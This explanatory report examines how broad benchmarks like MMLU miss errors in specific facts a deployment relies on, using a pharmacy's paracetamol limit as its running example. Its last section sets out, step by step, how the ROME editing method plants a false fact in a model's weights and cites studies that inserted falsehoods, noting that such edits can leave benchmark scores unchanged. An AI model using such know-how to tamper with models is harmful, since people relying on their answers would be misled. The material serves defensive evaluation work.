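# Testing the specific facts a language model deployment relies on, and what broad benchmarks miss

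## Facts, deployments and benchmark scores

Organisations now use language models, which are computer programs that produce text, to answer questions from customers, patients and students. They usually want evidence that the answers will be correct before relying on them. Much of the published evidence is scores on broad benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that cover many subjects and usually yield one average score. An organisation can also write a targeted test, a set of questions about the specific facts its own use of the model depends on.

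Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a language model in its website chat to answer questions about non-prescription medicines. The chain gives the model a page of instructions, a set of patient leaflets and a tool for searching them. A deployment is a model put to a particular use, together with its instructions, documents and tools. One fact this deployment has to get right is the daily limit for paracetamol. The standard limit for adults is 4 grams in 24 hours, or eight 500 mg tablets. An overdose can cause fatal liver damage, and because the person may feel well for the first day, they may have no reason to doubt a wrong answer from the chat.

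The paracetamol limit is a claim, meaning one checkable factual statement that the deployment must get right. The pharmacy's assistant relies on many others, such as the age below which children should not take aspirin, or which brand-name cold remedies contain paracetamol. A history tutor would rely on different claims, mostly about dates, names and the order of events.

### Weights and documents

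A model can produce the 4-gram figure from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Plenty of that text mentions the paracetamol limit, so a large model can usually state it from its weights alone, without documents or search. What a model can state this way is its parametric knowledge. The weights contain no labelled entry for paracetamol that a pharmacist could check, so in practice the pharmacist has to ask the model to find out what it will state.

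The figure can also come from a document that the deployment supplies. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes as a way to give models current information beyond what training stored in their parameters. When a customer types a question, a search tool finds the leaflet passages that most resemble it, and the software adds them to the model's input with the question before the model answers. If the limit changes, the pharmacy can replace a file instead of retraining the model.

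The model's weights still seem to matter once the leaflets are in the folder. A customer who asks "can I have another Lemsip?" has not used the word paracetamol, so a search that works by resemblance may return the wrong leaflet or nothing useful. The model may then answer from its weights, and the customer has no way to tell. Some questions also need more than one document, and Stanford HAI notes that standard retrieval can struggle when an answer has to combine information across documents. A customer who has taken six tablets and two sachets of a cold remedy needs the limit from one leaflet and the contents of the sachets from another. If the search finds only the first leaflet, the fact that the sachets contain paracetamol has to come from the weights.

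A model that answers correctly when given the leaflet may not have used it. Stanford HAI raises this problem for tests on long documents, where a good score may reflect what the model already had in its weights. If a regulator lowered the limit, a model that had been using the leaflet would switch to the leaflet's new figure, but one that had been relying on its weights might keep giving the old one. The pharmacy therefore has reason to test separately what the model states without the leaflet and what it states with it.

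### What MMLU measures

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon, usually one too abstract to measure directly. To assess mathematical reasoning, for example, researchers give a model school word problems and use the number of final answers that match the key as a proxy. The benchmark's construct validity is the extent to which that number supports claims about mathematical reasoning. Bean and colleagues take the term from psychological testing.

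The best-known broad benchmark of knowledge is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* because models were by then training on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous websites, while existing tests covered little of the specialised material in those sources. They wanted to measure how much knowledge a model picks up during pretraining, the first, general round of training, and how well it can apply that knowledge.

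MMLU covers 57 subjects, among them elementary mathematics, US history, law, marketing and professional medicine. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The test set has at least 100 questions per subject and 14,079 in total, according to the paper, though the version that evaluators commonly download has 14,042.

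Each question comes with four options, labelled A to D. In the original procedure, the model receives a line naming the subject, up to five worked examples with their answers, and then the question. The model assigns a probability to each letter, and the evaluator takes the most probable one as the model's answer. The score is the share of questions on which that letter matches the answer key. Random guessing would score about 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate expert performance at roughly 89.8%, based partly on what they call an educated guess.

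The strongest models have now passed that mark and have little room left to improve on the test. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on Global MMLU, which extends the test to 42 languages. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits a curve to the best MMLU scores up to December 2025 and estimates that they level off at about 94% too. Errors in the test probably account for some of the missing 6%, since *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain them.

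Some developers no longer report scores on the original MMLU. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, and cautions that a developer may drop a benchmark for reasons of cost or positioning. MMLU's harder successor, MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question, is also falling out of use. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 91.5% on MMLU-Pro, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the test as a legacy evaluation.

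Researchers call this saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a saturated benchmark as one on which the top models score near the observed ceiling and too close together to tell apart statistically. The researchers do not regard saturation as bad in itself, since it may simply mean that models can do the task, provided the benchmark was a valid measure to begin with. But it makes MMLU a poor guide for a pharmacy choosing among leading models, because they would all have about the same high score.

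### Multiple-choice and free-form answers

A multiple-choice question includes the correct answer among its options, and the model has to pick it out. An example is "What is the most paracetamol a healthy adult should take in 24 hours: (A) 2 g, (B) 4 g, (C) 6 g or (D) 8 g?" Pharmacy customers ask free-form questions, which have no options, so the model has to produce the answer in its own words.

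Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free text is hard to evaluate and had no standard metric. A computer can grade a multiple-choice answer by comparing two letters, but with free text someone has to decide whether "eight tablets" matches "4 grams", or whether an answer that gives the right limit and then suggests an extra dose at bedtime is correct. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 46.4% used free responses for at least some questions and 40.0% used multiple choice.

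On a multiple-choice question, a model with no information about paracetamol still has a one-in-four chance of picking the right letter. The test also can't reveal that the model would answer 40 grams if that isn't one of the options. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) makes a related criticism of MMLU, that it reduces the ability to write open-ended answers to choosing a single correct option. Multiple choice can still be useful for checking a fact, but a correct letter is weaker evidence than a correct sentence of how the model will answer in a chat window.

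### What a targeted test is for

A targeted test starts from a claim list, a written list of the claims a deployment relies on. Each entry includes the claim's source, its date and the consequence if it is wrong. The pharmacy's entry for paracetamol would give the 4-gram limit, the leaflet or guidance it came from, the date someone last checked it, and a note that an error could cause fatal liver damage. The test questions then check the claims on the list.

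Broad benchmarks use individual questions differently. Bean and colleagues observe that a benchmark's questions are in effect a sample from a much larger set that could have served equally well. For instance, MMLU's professional medicine section asks which damaged blood vessel explains a patient's test results after a thyroid operation. That question represents thousands of other medical questions. If the test's makers had used an equally difficult question about kidneys instead, the score would mean the same thing.

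Questions on a targeted test can't be swapped in this way. A question about ibuprofen cannot replace the question about paracetamol, because the pharmacy wants to test the model on paracetamol. The test still involves some sampling, since customers can ask about the limit in countless ways and the test can include only a few of them. But the pharmacy is generalising to other ways of asking about the same claim, not estimating the model's knowledge of medicine.

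The same score also means different things in the two kinds of test. On MMLU, 94% is close to the best that any model has achieved. If the pharmacy tests 100 claims and the model gets 94 right, the pharmacy has identified six specific errors that it cannot let the assistant make. What it does next depends on the errors, since one about the flavour of a cough syrup, for example, is not urgent.

Hendrycks and colleagues intended MMLU to expose weaknesses, and argued that its range of subjects made it ideal for finding a model's blind spots. It can identify weak subjects, and a low score in professional law is a good reason not to build a legal assistant on that model. It was never meant to establish whether a model has one particular rule or dose right, so it seems unfair to criticize it for not doing so. A broad benchmark also gives some indication of how a model will handle questions that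 nobody thought to list, which a targeted test is not designed to do.

The benchmark literature also supports direct testing. When a benchmark depends on world knowledge it isn't meant to measure, Bean and colleagues advise testing that knowledge directly first, so that a missing fact isn't mistaken for a lack of skill. The same approach suits a deployment. If the assistant gives bad advice about combining two medicines, it helps to know whether it got the ingredients or the arithmetic wrong.

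### How a single fact goes wrong

A model that is generally well informed can still be wrong about one thing, and there are several ways for this to happen.

- The model never learned the fact. It may be rare in the training text, or newer than all of it. A medicine that went on sale last month is unlikely to be in any model's weights.
- The fact has changed. A regulator lowers a limit, and nearly all the text the model trained on still gives the old one. Answer keys age in the same way: Gema and colleagues point out that MMLU's law and accounting questions assume US rules that may go out of date.
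- The model learned the fact from false text. Training adjusts the weights to predict the text it is given, true or not, and the web contains honest mistakes, jokes and falsehoods that people put there on purpose.
- Someone edited it. A knowledge edit is a direct change to a model's weights that aims to alter one fact and leave the rest alone. People can use edits to correct errors or to plant them, and an organisation that downloads a model from a public site cannot tell by looking at the weights whether anyone has done so.
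- The fact was in the original model, and compression or retraining lost it. Companies that host models often store the weights at lower numerical precision, which is called quantization, to make them faster and cheaper to run. They may also train a model further, to change its tone or add a skill, and disturb other answers along the way.

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares the versions of open models that hosting companies serve with reference copies that the firm runs itself, and some of the served versions score lower. The index covers tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents. It lists quantization, a form of compression, as one possible cause of the differences, along with capped output lengths and bugs. The results are evidence that two copies of a model with the same name can differ in accuracy, but they do not establish that either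 copy has lost a particular fact.

Neither the customer nor the pharmacy can tell from a single answer of "6 grams" which of these causes produced it, and the remedy depends on the cause. Supplying a current leaflet may be enough if the fact is new or has changed, whereas a model that someone has tampered with is probably not worth keeping. Dated test results help narrow down the cause. If the assistant gave the right limit in September and the wrong one in October, and only the hosting company's version of the model changed in between, the pharmacy can start by investigating that change.

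## How an average score hides single wrong answers

Suppose the hosting company's October version of the model gives the paracetamol limit as 6 grams, and the company reports an MMLU score of 90%, the same as in September. MMLU may have no question about the paracetamol limit. If it does, one question barely affects the average, and the model may have gained a right answer on an unrelated question. The test's answer key may even have the limit wrong. Each of these effects can be roughly estimated.

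### Facts that no question touches

A score can only change if the model's answer to some question on the test changes. To estimate the chance that a broad benchmark covers an altered fact, suppose that a model can state N separate facts, that the benchmark tests n of them at random, and that someone has altered k of the N. Any one fact has a chance of n/N of being on the test, and a chance of 1 − n/N of being left off. The chance that all k altered facts are left off is about (1 − n/N)^k, so the chance that the test covers at least one of them is about

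1 − (1 − n/N)^k

With MMLU's 14,042 questions and an N of 10 million, the chance that MMLU covers a single altered fact is 0.14%, or about 1 in 700. With ten altered facts, the chance that it covers at least one is 1.4%. Someone would have to alter about 490 facts for MMLU to have an even chance of covering at least one.

The figure of 10 million is illustrative. Nobody has counted the facts in a large model, and the total would depend on whether "4 grams a day" and "eight 500 mg tablets a day" count as one fact or two. The chances for some other values follow.

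| Facts the model can state (N) | 1 altered fact | 10 altered facts | 100 altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| 10 million | 0.14% | 1.4% | 13% |
| 100 million | 0.014% | 0.14% | 1.4% |

*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about which row is realistic. It analyses an unusually large attempt to record what one model will state. The project's software asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for statements about a starting subject, then for statements about each new name in the answers, and so on. This cost over $14,000 and produced more than 100 million assertions about 6 million people, places and things. For comparison, the volunteer-edited database Wikidata has 1.62 billion assertions, and two well-known tests of models' factual recall have 18,000 and 50,000.

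Only about 75% of GPT-4.1's assertions were accurate, so they amount to fewer than 100 million facts. But *GPTKB Studio* (2026), which presents a tool for the same kind of extraction, describes its results as a lower bound on what a model holds, because the wording of the request affects what the model outputs. So 10 million is probably low for a large model, and 0.14% probably overstates the benchmark's coverage.

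The same model scored 90.2% on MMLU, well above the 75% from the extraction project. The gap is only weak evidence that models do better on topics examiners ask about than on everything else they state, because the two tasks are very different. MMLU offers four options, while the extraction project had the model generate statements about increasingly obscure subjects.

The assumption of a random draw is also wrong, so a fact's real chance of being tested may be higher or lower. Examiners favour facts that matter, so the effects of a paracetamol overdose are more likely to appear than the birthplace of a minor footballer. One question can also depend on several facts. If every MMLU question depended on five, the chance of covering one altered fact out of 10 million would rise to about 0.7%. The chance is practically zero for facts about a medicine that went on sale last month, because MMLU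 dates from 2020, and for the pharmacy chain's own rules.

A pharmacist worried about one particular fact can easily search the questions for the word "paracetamol" instead of using the formula. The formula is more useful for facts that nobody has thought to search for.

### One question among 14,042

If MMLU does ask about the paracetamol limit and the altered model picks the wrong answer, its score falls by one question in 14,042, or 0.007 percentage points. Companies usually report scores to one decimal place at most, so the reported score would probably not change.

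Even an unrounded score comes with a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample of the larger set that they stand for. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole set, and its standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample of questions to another. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n questions is

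√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 90% accuracy on 14,042 questions, the standard error is about 0.25 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which is about 0.5 points, or 70 questions. A model could therefore lose 70 right answers, net of any gains, and its new score would still fall inside the margin around the old one. If both scores have their own margin, as when two companies each test a model on their own selection of questions, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 0.36 points. A net loss of nearly 100 right answers would then fit inside the margin.

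However, this margin is wrong for comparing two versions of a model on the same questions. Most of the uncertainty comes from which questions happen to be on the test, and that is the same for both versions. Miller recommends taking the difference on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. Suppose the October version loses exactly 70 right answers and is otherwise identical. If the two scores are treated as separate, they differ by about 1.4 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. Pairing the answers reduces the standard error to 0.06 points, which puts the same loss more than eight standard errors from zero.

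Pairing the two versions' answers to each question reduces noise because most answers are the same in both. It also produces a list of the questions whose answers changed. A pharmacist looking for one wrong dose may find this list more useful than the significance test, because it would show a changed answer about paracetamol even though a single change is far too small to be statistically significant.

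Some noise remains after pairing. Many deployments have the model choose its words with some randomness, so the same model can be right on one run and wrong on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. In paired comparisons on 500 competition maths problems, the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much noise as the randomness in the answers. Averaging reduces the noise from that randomness. In one comparison of models during training, the difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero with one answer per question, and 3.5 after averaging the results on each question over five successive saved copies of each model.

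Reporting a separate score for each subject also reduces the dilution, but it makes the scores noisier. MMLU's smallest subjects have about 100 questions, so one wrong answer lowers the score by a full point. However, the standard error at 90% accuracy rises to 3 points, so a one-point fall still means little on its own. Subject scores are better suited to detecting damage that spreads through a whole subject, which training on false text can cause.

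### Flips, churn and net change

Comparing answers question by question also reveals changes unrelated to sampling error. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, gave 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro to two successive versions of a small open model from Meta, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The newer version scored 0.6 points lower. The table sorts the questions by whether each version got them right. The bottom row is approximate because it relies on the rounded change in score.

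| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before the update** | 674 | 277 |
| **Wrong before the update** | about 259 | about 1,790 |

A flip is a question whose answer changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, between two versions of a model. Here, 277 questions flip in one direction and about 259 in the other. Churn is the share of questions that flip, which is 536 out of 3,000, or about 18%. The net change is the difference between the two versions' scores, which is 18 questions, or 0.6 percentage points. Because flips in opposite directions cancel, the net change can never exceed the churn, and it equals the churn only if every flip goes the same way.

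Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that pieces of knowledge aren't interchangeable, because learning about one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Nor would a newly correct answer about marketing make up for giving a pharmacy the wrong dose. The net change in score is the right measure for purposes where the questions are interchangeable, since a model that loses 259 right answers and gains 259 others is then no worse than before.

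*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the use of flips to evaluate compressed models. (Sheng and Lu trace work on right-to-wrong flips to 2021 papers about updating language and vision models.) Developers commonly justified compression by reporting that a model's benchmark scores had hardly changed. Dutta and colleagues tested six quantization methods on seven benchmarks, including MMLU. Accuracy changed by at most 2 points, but churn, which they call "% flips", reached 13.6%. Only one method, a fairly mild 8-bit one, left nearly all answers unchanged. When they removed layers from a model one by one, churn rose almost linearly while accuracy stayed about the same.

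Their measure of churn leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Counting them would have raised the MMLU figure by 43%. If a model changes its answer from a limit of 6 grams to one of 40 grams, both wrong, neither its score nor its churn is affected.

#### Why the losses and gains balance

Damage to a model can produce nearly as many new right answers as new wrong ones, and the reason is not obvious. On a four-option test, changing a right answer always makes it wrong, while changing a wrong answer makes it right only if the model picks the one correct option among the remaining three. Most models also start with more right answers than wrong ones, so one would expect losses to outnumber gains by a wide margin.

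Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to how close the model was to choosing differently, which they measured as the gap between the probabilities of its first and second choices. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Compression adds small errors to these probabilities, and these errors are more likely to change the order of the top two options when the gap is small. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of that model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

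If the model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, at those rates it loses 30 right answers and changes 53 wrong ones. If a third of the 53 became correct, the model would gain about 18 right answers, for a net loss of 1.2 points. Dutta and colleagues found that the share is usually above a third, because the remaining options aren't equally likely. At one half, the model would gain 26 and the net loss would be only 0.4 points, even though 5.6% of answers had switched between right and wrong (the churn).

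This explanation suggests that the balance depends partly on the model's score. A model that scores 94% on MMLU can gain on only 6% of the questions. If its score stays at 94%, it can lose on at most 6%, so churn cannot exceed 12%. Dutta and colleagues also found fewer flips in larger models and on easier tests, with only 2–4% on a set of trivia questions. The strongest current models probably have much less churn on MMLU than the ones in these studies. Even so, 6% of MMLU is more than 840 questions, and a wrong answer about paracetamol could be among them.

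#### Singh's survey of compressed models

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in other people's published test results. Each of the 1,707 comparisons pairs a compressed model with its original on one task, using only questions whose full text was identical for both. The models ranged from 1.3 billion to 405 billion parameters. Median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net change of 2.2 points. The ratio varied between comparisons, and its median was 3.85 among those where the score changed.

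In 145 comparisons the two models had exactly the same score, yet 128 of these comparisons had flips, and the median churn across all 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, 17.17% of a compressed model's answers in one MMLU subject went from right to wrong and another 17.17% went from wrong to right, so its score stayed the same although about a third of its answers had changed.

That subject had only 198 questions, and exact ties are easier to get on a small test. There are other reasons to be careful with the survey:

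- Of the 1,707 comparisons, 1,398 come from a public leaderboard's archive of models that volunteers compressed, mostly from 2023. A pair is in the archive only if somebody chose to submit both models.
- The other 309 come from one vendor's tests of its own, newer compressed models. Median churn there was only 4.8%, against a median net change of 0.9 points.
- A later check found that faults in the software had left out many usable comparisons. Singh repaired this after seeing the first results, which enlarged the survey by nearly half, and published both versions.

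Singh presents the survey as a record of the evidence in circulation and makes no claim about how compression behaves in general. It seems safe to conclude that there is often a good deal of churn even when scores match, but less safe to apply the 12% or 7.2% figure to any particular model. The ratio of churn to net change may apply more widely, since it was 5.2 in both sets of comparisons even though the newer models had about a third as much churn.

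Singh also compared two 4-bit compression methods in a controlled experiment. On 1,000 school maths problems, the two compressed copies of one model scored 0.58 points apart, yet 9.1% of the problems were right under the first method and wrong under the second, and 8.5% were the reverse. Both methods use a random sample of text for calibration, and in five of the eight model-benchmark pairings, a different sample was enough to change which method scored higher. Median churn across the eight pairings was 12.7 times the net change. Two compressed copies tend to be closer in overall accuracy than either is to the original, so comparing scores is least informative when an organisation is choosing between compressed copies.

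A reader can't calculate churn from two published scores, because that requires both models' answers to each question. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none came with those answers for the tasks it covered. An organisation that wants to know the churn will usually have to run both versions itself. It can then use a formula from Singh to calculate how many questions it would need to show that the two scores are within a chosen margin of each other.

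#### Flips between successive versions

One would expect more churn from a new version than from compression, because a new version is meant to change the model and compression is not. Sheng and Lu studied five updates to small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives their results on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with churn calculated from the counts they report.

| Update | Change in score (points) | Right before | Of those, wrong after | Churn |
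|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) | 26% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29.1%) | 18% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 826 | 234 (28.3%) | 17% |
| Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5 | +8.2 | 999 | 274 (27.4%) | 26% |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | +14.2 | 880 | 217 (24.7%) | 29% |

In the last row, Gemma 2 scored 14 points higher than its predecessor but still got wrong about a quarter of the questions its predecessor had got right. Qwen 3 also got some questions wrong that Qwen 2.5 had got right. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 answered the blue whale, which matched the answer key, while Qwen 3 answered the howler monkey. Such losses were much rarer on school maths problems, where Qwen 3 got wrong only 2.6% of the questions Qwen 2.5 had got right.

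In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tried to separate real changes from chance by asking each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. A question counted as changed only if its success rate moved by more than the models' randomness would explain. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the average score rose by 1.6 points, with 11.0% of questions reliably better and 10.3% reliably worse. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, it rose by 2.8 points, with 15.3% better and 12.7% worse. More questions got worse than better in physics for Llama and in law for Qwen.

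One of Cacioli's own checks weakens the Qwen result. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels, the number of questions on which Qwen 3 was worse fell within the range that shuffling could produce. Llama 3.1's score fell by 0.6 points in Sheng and Lu's study but rose by 1.6 in Cacioli's. The studies used different selections of questions and different ways of getting answers, and both changes are small enough that these differences could affect their direction. But both studies found that many individual answers changed in each direction.

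#### Flips that are not lost facts

Some right-to-wrong flips are random and don't show that the model has lost a fact. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, gave an unmodified model the same 40 hard maths and programming problems twice, with a typical amount of randomness in its choice of words. The outcome differed on nine of them, a churn of 22.5%. In Cacioli's study, a quarter of the Llama flips flagged by a single run per question were not reliable changes, and single runs missed 42% of the reliable ones.

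Other losses occur because the earlier model guessed correctly by luck and the later one did not. Harmon and colleagues propose a correction that assumes a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options. Sheng and Lu's questions have ten options, so even guessing produces about nine wrong answers for every right one. Llama 3 got 2,049 questions wrong, so about 228 of its 951 right answers would have been lucky guesses. If Llama 3.1 then guessed afresh, the correction attributes about 157 of the 277 losses to chance, leaving about 120 that guessing does not explain.

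The correction probably goes too far, since two versions of one model are likely to guess alike. But Sheng and Lu's results point in the same direction, because on MMLU-Pro the answers most likely to flip were those the older model gave with little confidence. This is mildly reassuring about a fact as common in training text as the paracetamol limit, but not about one that someone has altered on purpose.

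The format of an answer can also cause a flip. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models before and after further training, and some of the apparent forgetting came from models that had stopped following the test's format. Some gave a number instead of the required letter, and others put the answer inside computer code. The software that reads the answers can have an even larger effect. Singh rescored the same model outputs with a different rule for picking out the final answer, and the score on school maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

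After allowing for guesses, Harmon and colleagues found that forgetting was mostly low to moderate. It was highest for questions about culture and general knowledge, while gains were largest in maths and logic. This cancellation is less random than the kind Dutta and colleagues describe, because training that improves a model's reasoning can offset lost facts in the average score. A pharmacy that relies on a few hundred facts might therefore be dissatisfied with a model that its developer has reason to like.

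### When the answer key is wrong

An error in the answer key causes an error in the score. If someone copied the wrong letter into the key, so that it gave 6 grams as the paracetamol limit, a model that correctly chose 4 grams would lose the point. The altered October model would choose 6 grams and be marked right, so the alteration would have raised its score.

Errors of this kind are fairly common in MMLU. For the study behind the 6.49% estimate, Gema and colleagues had 14 experts re-annotate 100 randomly chosen questions from each of the 57 subjects, producing a set of 5,700 called MMLU-Redux. The experts first judged whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether the answer key listed that option. They found errors in more than 9% of the questions. The estimate for all of MMLU is lower because the sample gave every subject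 equal weight, although the subjects differ in size. At 6.49%, about 910 of MMLU's 14,042 questions would contain an error, though only some of those errors are in the key.

The errors are concentrated in certain subjects. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions contained errors, and the answer key was wrong for roughly a third. One error is the suggestion that sending the American army to West Africa would prevent Ebola outbreaks. Many of the virology questions with wrong keys are quite simple, so Gema and colleagues suspect errors in copying the questions from a textbook. In formal logic, one question counts a formula as correct but an equivalent formula without the brackets as incorrect. The experts agreed almost completely about formal logic but less closely about virology, so the 57% is also an estimate.

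A model can match a wrong answer key by making the same mistake, by guessing, or by having learned the key from training text that included the benchmark's questions and answers. Gema and colleagues looked for signs of this last cause in the seven subjects with the most errors. Models generally did worse on the flawed questions, as expected. In professional law and formal logic, though, they scored about the same or even higher on the flawed questions, which the researchers regard as possible evidence of memorisation. This isn't conclusive, because some questions count as flawed for being unclear or having two correct options, and a model can match the key on those without having seen it before.

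Gema and colleagues also compared ten leading models' published scores with their scores on the error-free questions alone, and the rankings changed. In virology, the largest Llama 3.1 model went from 16th place to joint first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from joint first to fifth. But the gap between first and fifth was small. If 57 of the 100 sampled questions were flawed, 43 remained, and the first- and fifth-place scores of 93% and 91% correspond to 40 and 39 right answers, a difference of one question.

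One change in ranking can't be due to the answer key. GPT-4's score on the human sexuality questions fell from 91% to 43% once the flawed questions were removed. Removing questions could cause that drop only if at least 84% of them were flawed, and no subject had a share close to that. The original scores came from a separate evaluation project, so a difference in how the two groups ran the test or read the answers seems more likely.

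The size of the correction in virology is better evidence than the rankings. All ten models originally scored between 55% and 60%, but they scored between 86% and 93% on the error-free questions. Someone choosing a model for a virology laboratory could have concluded from the original scores that none of the ten knew much about the subject, although errors in the test caused much of the shortfall.

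A targeted test can also have errors in its answer key. These affect the result for a given claim more, because the test may have only a few questions about that claim and they will probably share the same error. But the pharmacy's list is short, so a pharmacist can check a hundred answers against the current leaflets in a day or two, whereas re-annotating well under half of MMLU took 14 experts.

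## How one fact can be changed while benchmark scores stay the same

The estimates of how easily a model could give a 6-gram paracetamol limit without changing its MMLU score assumed that altering this one answer doesn't affect the model's other answers. If the alteration also made the model worse at law or algebra, its score would fall and the change would be noticeable.

Researchers have deliberately altered facts in models, either by editing the weights directly or by training on false text, and then run benchmarks. Single edits have mostly left the scores unchanged, although some experiments used benchmarks that could hardly have shown a difference.

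### How ROME changes one fact

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. The editor needs access to the model's weights, so they could be anyone who downloads a publicly available model, or an insider at a company that runs one.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. ROME relies on evidence that the MLPs hold many of a model's factual associations.

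Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, describe an MLP as a store of keys and values. It has two matrices of weights, W₁ and W₂, with a simple function σ between them. From an incoming vector h it computes

k = σ(W₁h) and v = W₂k

where k is the key and v is the value. If the text mentions paracetamol, the key acts roughly as a label for paracetamol, and the value carries information that later layers turn into "4 grams". Changing only W₂ gives the same key a new value. To plant the 6-gram limit, an editor would take three steps:

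1. Run the word "paracetamol" through the model and record its key k at one chosen layer.
2. Find a value v* that makes the model complete the sentence with "6 grams". The editor starts from the existing value and adjusts it in small steps, each of which makes "6 grams" more probable.
3. Replace W₂ with a new matrix W₂′ that turns k into v*.

The formula for the new matrix is

W₂′ = W₂ + (v* − W₂k)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

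Here v* − W₂k is the difference between the new value and the old one. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text by adding up kkᵀ over many of them, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. (Han and colleagues define C with a single key, but that matrix would have no inverse.) A column times a row is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name.

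Multiplying W₂′ by k shows that the edit works, because the fraction cancels and leaves v*. For the key q of some other subject, the value changes by

s(v* − W₂k), where s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Every other value therefore moves along the same line as the paracetamol value, but only by a fraction s of the distance. For paracetamol, s is 1. If s were 0.01 for aspirin, the aspirin value would move 1% as far. The matrix C⁻¹ helps keep s small for keys common in ordinary text. Of all the matrices that turn k into v*, the edited matrix makes the smallest total squared change to the values of the keys that went into C.

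A small shift in a value rarely changes an answer unless the model's top two choices were already close, as Dutta and colleagues found with compression. If the model strongly favours one option on a contract law question, its answer should stay the same after the paracetamol edit. Side effects seem most likely on other questions about paracetamol, since those produce nearly the same key.

However, s is rarely exactly zero, so each ROME edit slightly alters the model's internal representation of every input, as Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stealth edits to large language models*. Nobody can guarantee that overall performance won't decline, particularly after many edits.

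### How researchers score an edit

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists three standard measures of an edit, though their names vary from paper to paper.

- The success score, also known as reliability or efficacy, is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt that the editor used.
- The paraphrase score, or generalization, is how often it gives the new answer to reworded versions of that prompt.
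- The locality score, or specificity, is how often its answers to unrelated prompts stay the same.

Some researchers add a portability score, which measures whether the new answer carries over to related questions. After an edit about vaccines, for example, they might ask the model about immunizations.

The scores also depend on what counts as a match. Han and colleagues count matching tokens, so if the target were "6 grams a day", a model that still answered "4 grams a day" would get most of the credit even though the edit had failed. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) count a response only if it means the same as the target. They used ROME to insert everyday falsehoods, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", and specialised ones about subjects such as bone cells. The table gives their results for the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (weights).

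| Score after a ROME edit | Everyday falsehoods | Specialised falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 90% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 70% | 47% |
| Portability | 72% | 29% |

Before the edits, the model gave the false answers at most 10% of the time. The success rate for everyday falsehoods ranged from 45% to 90% across the five models that Chen and colleagues tried. An edit can also change the answer to one wording of a question but not another, so a pharmacist who asked an edited model about paracetamol only once, in different words from the editor's, might well get the right answer.

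A high locality score is evidence only about the unrelated prompts that the researchers chose, usually a few for each edit. To look for wider damage, they have to run a broader test.

### PoisonGPT

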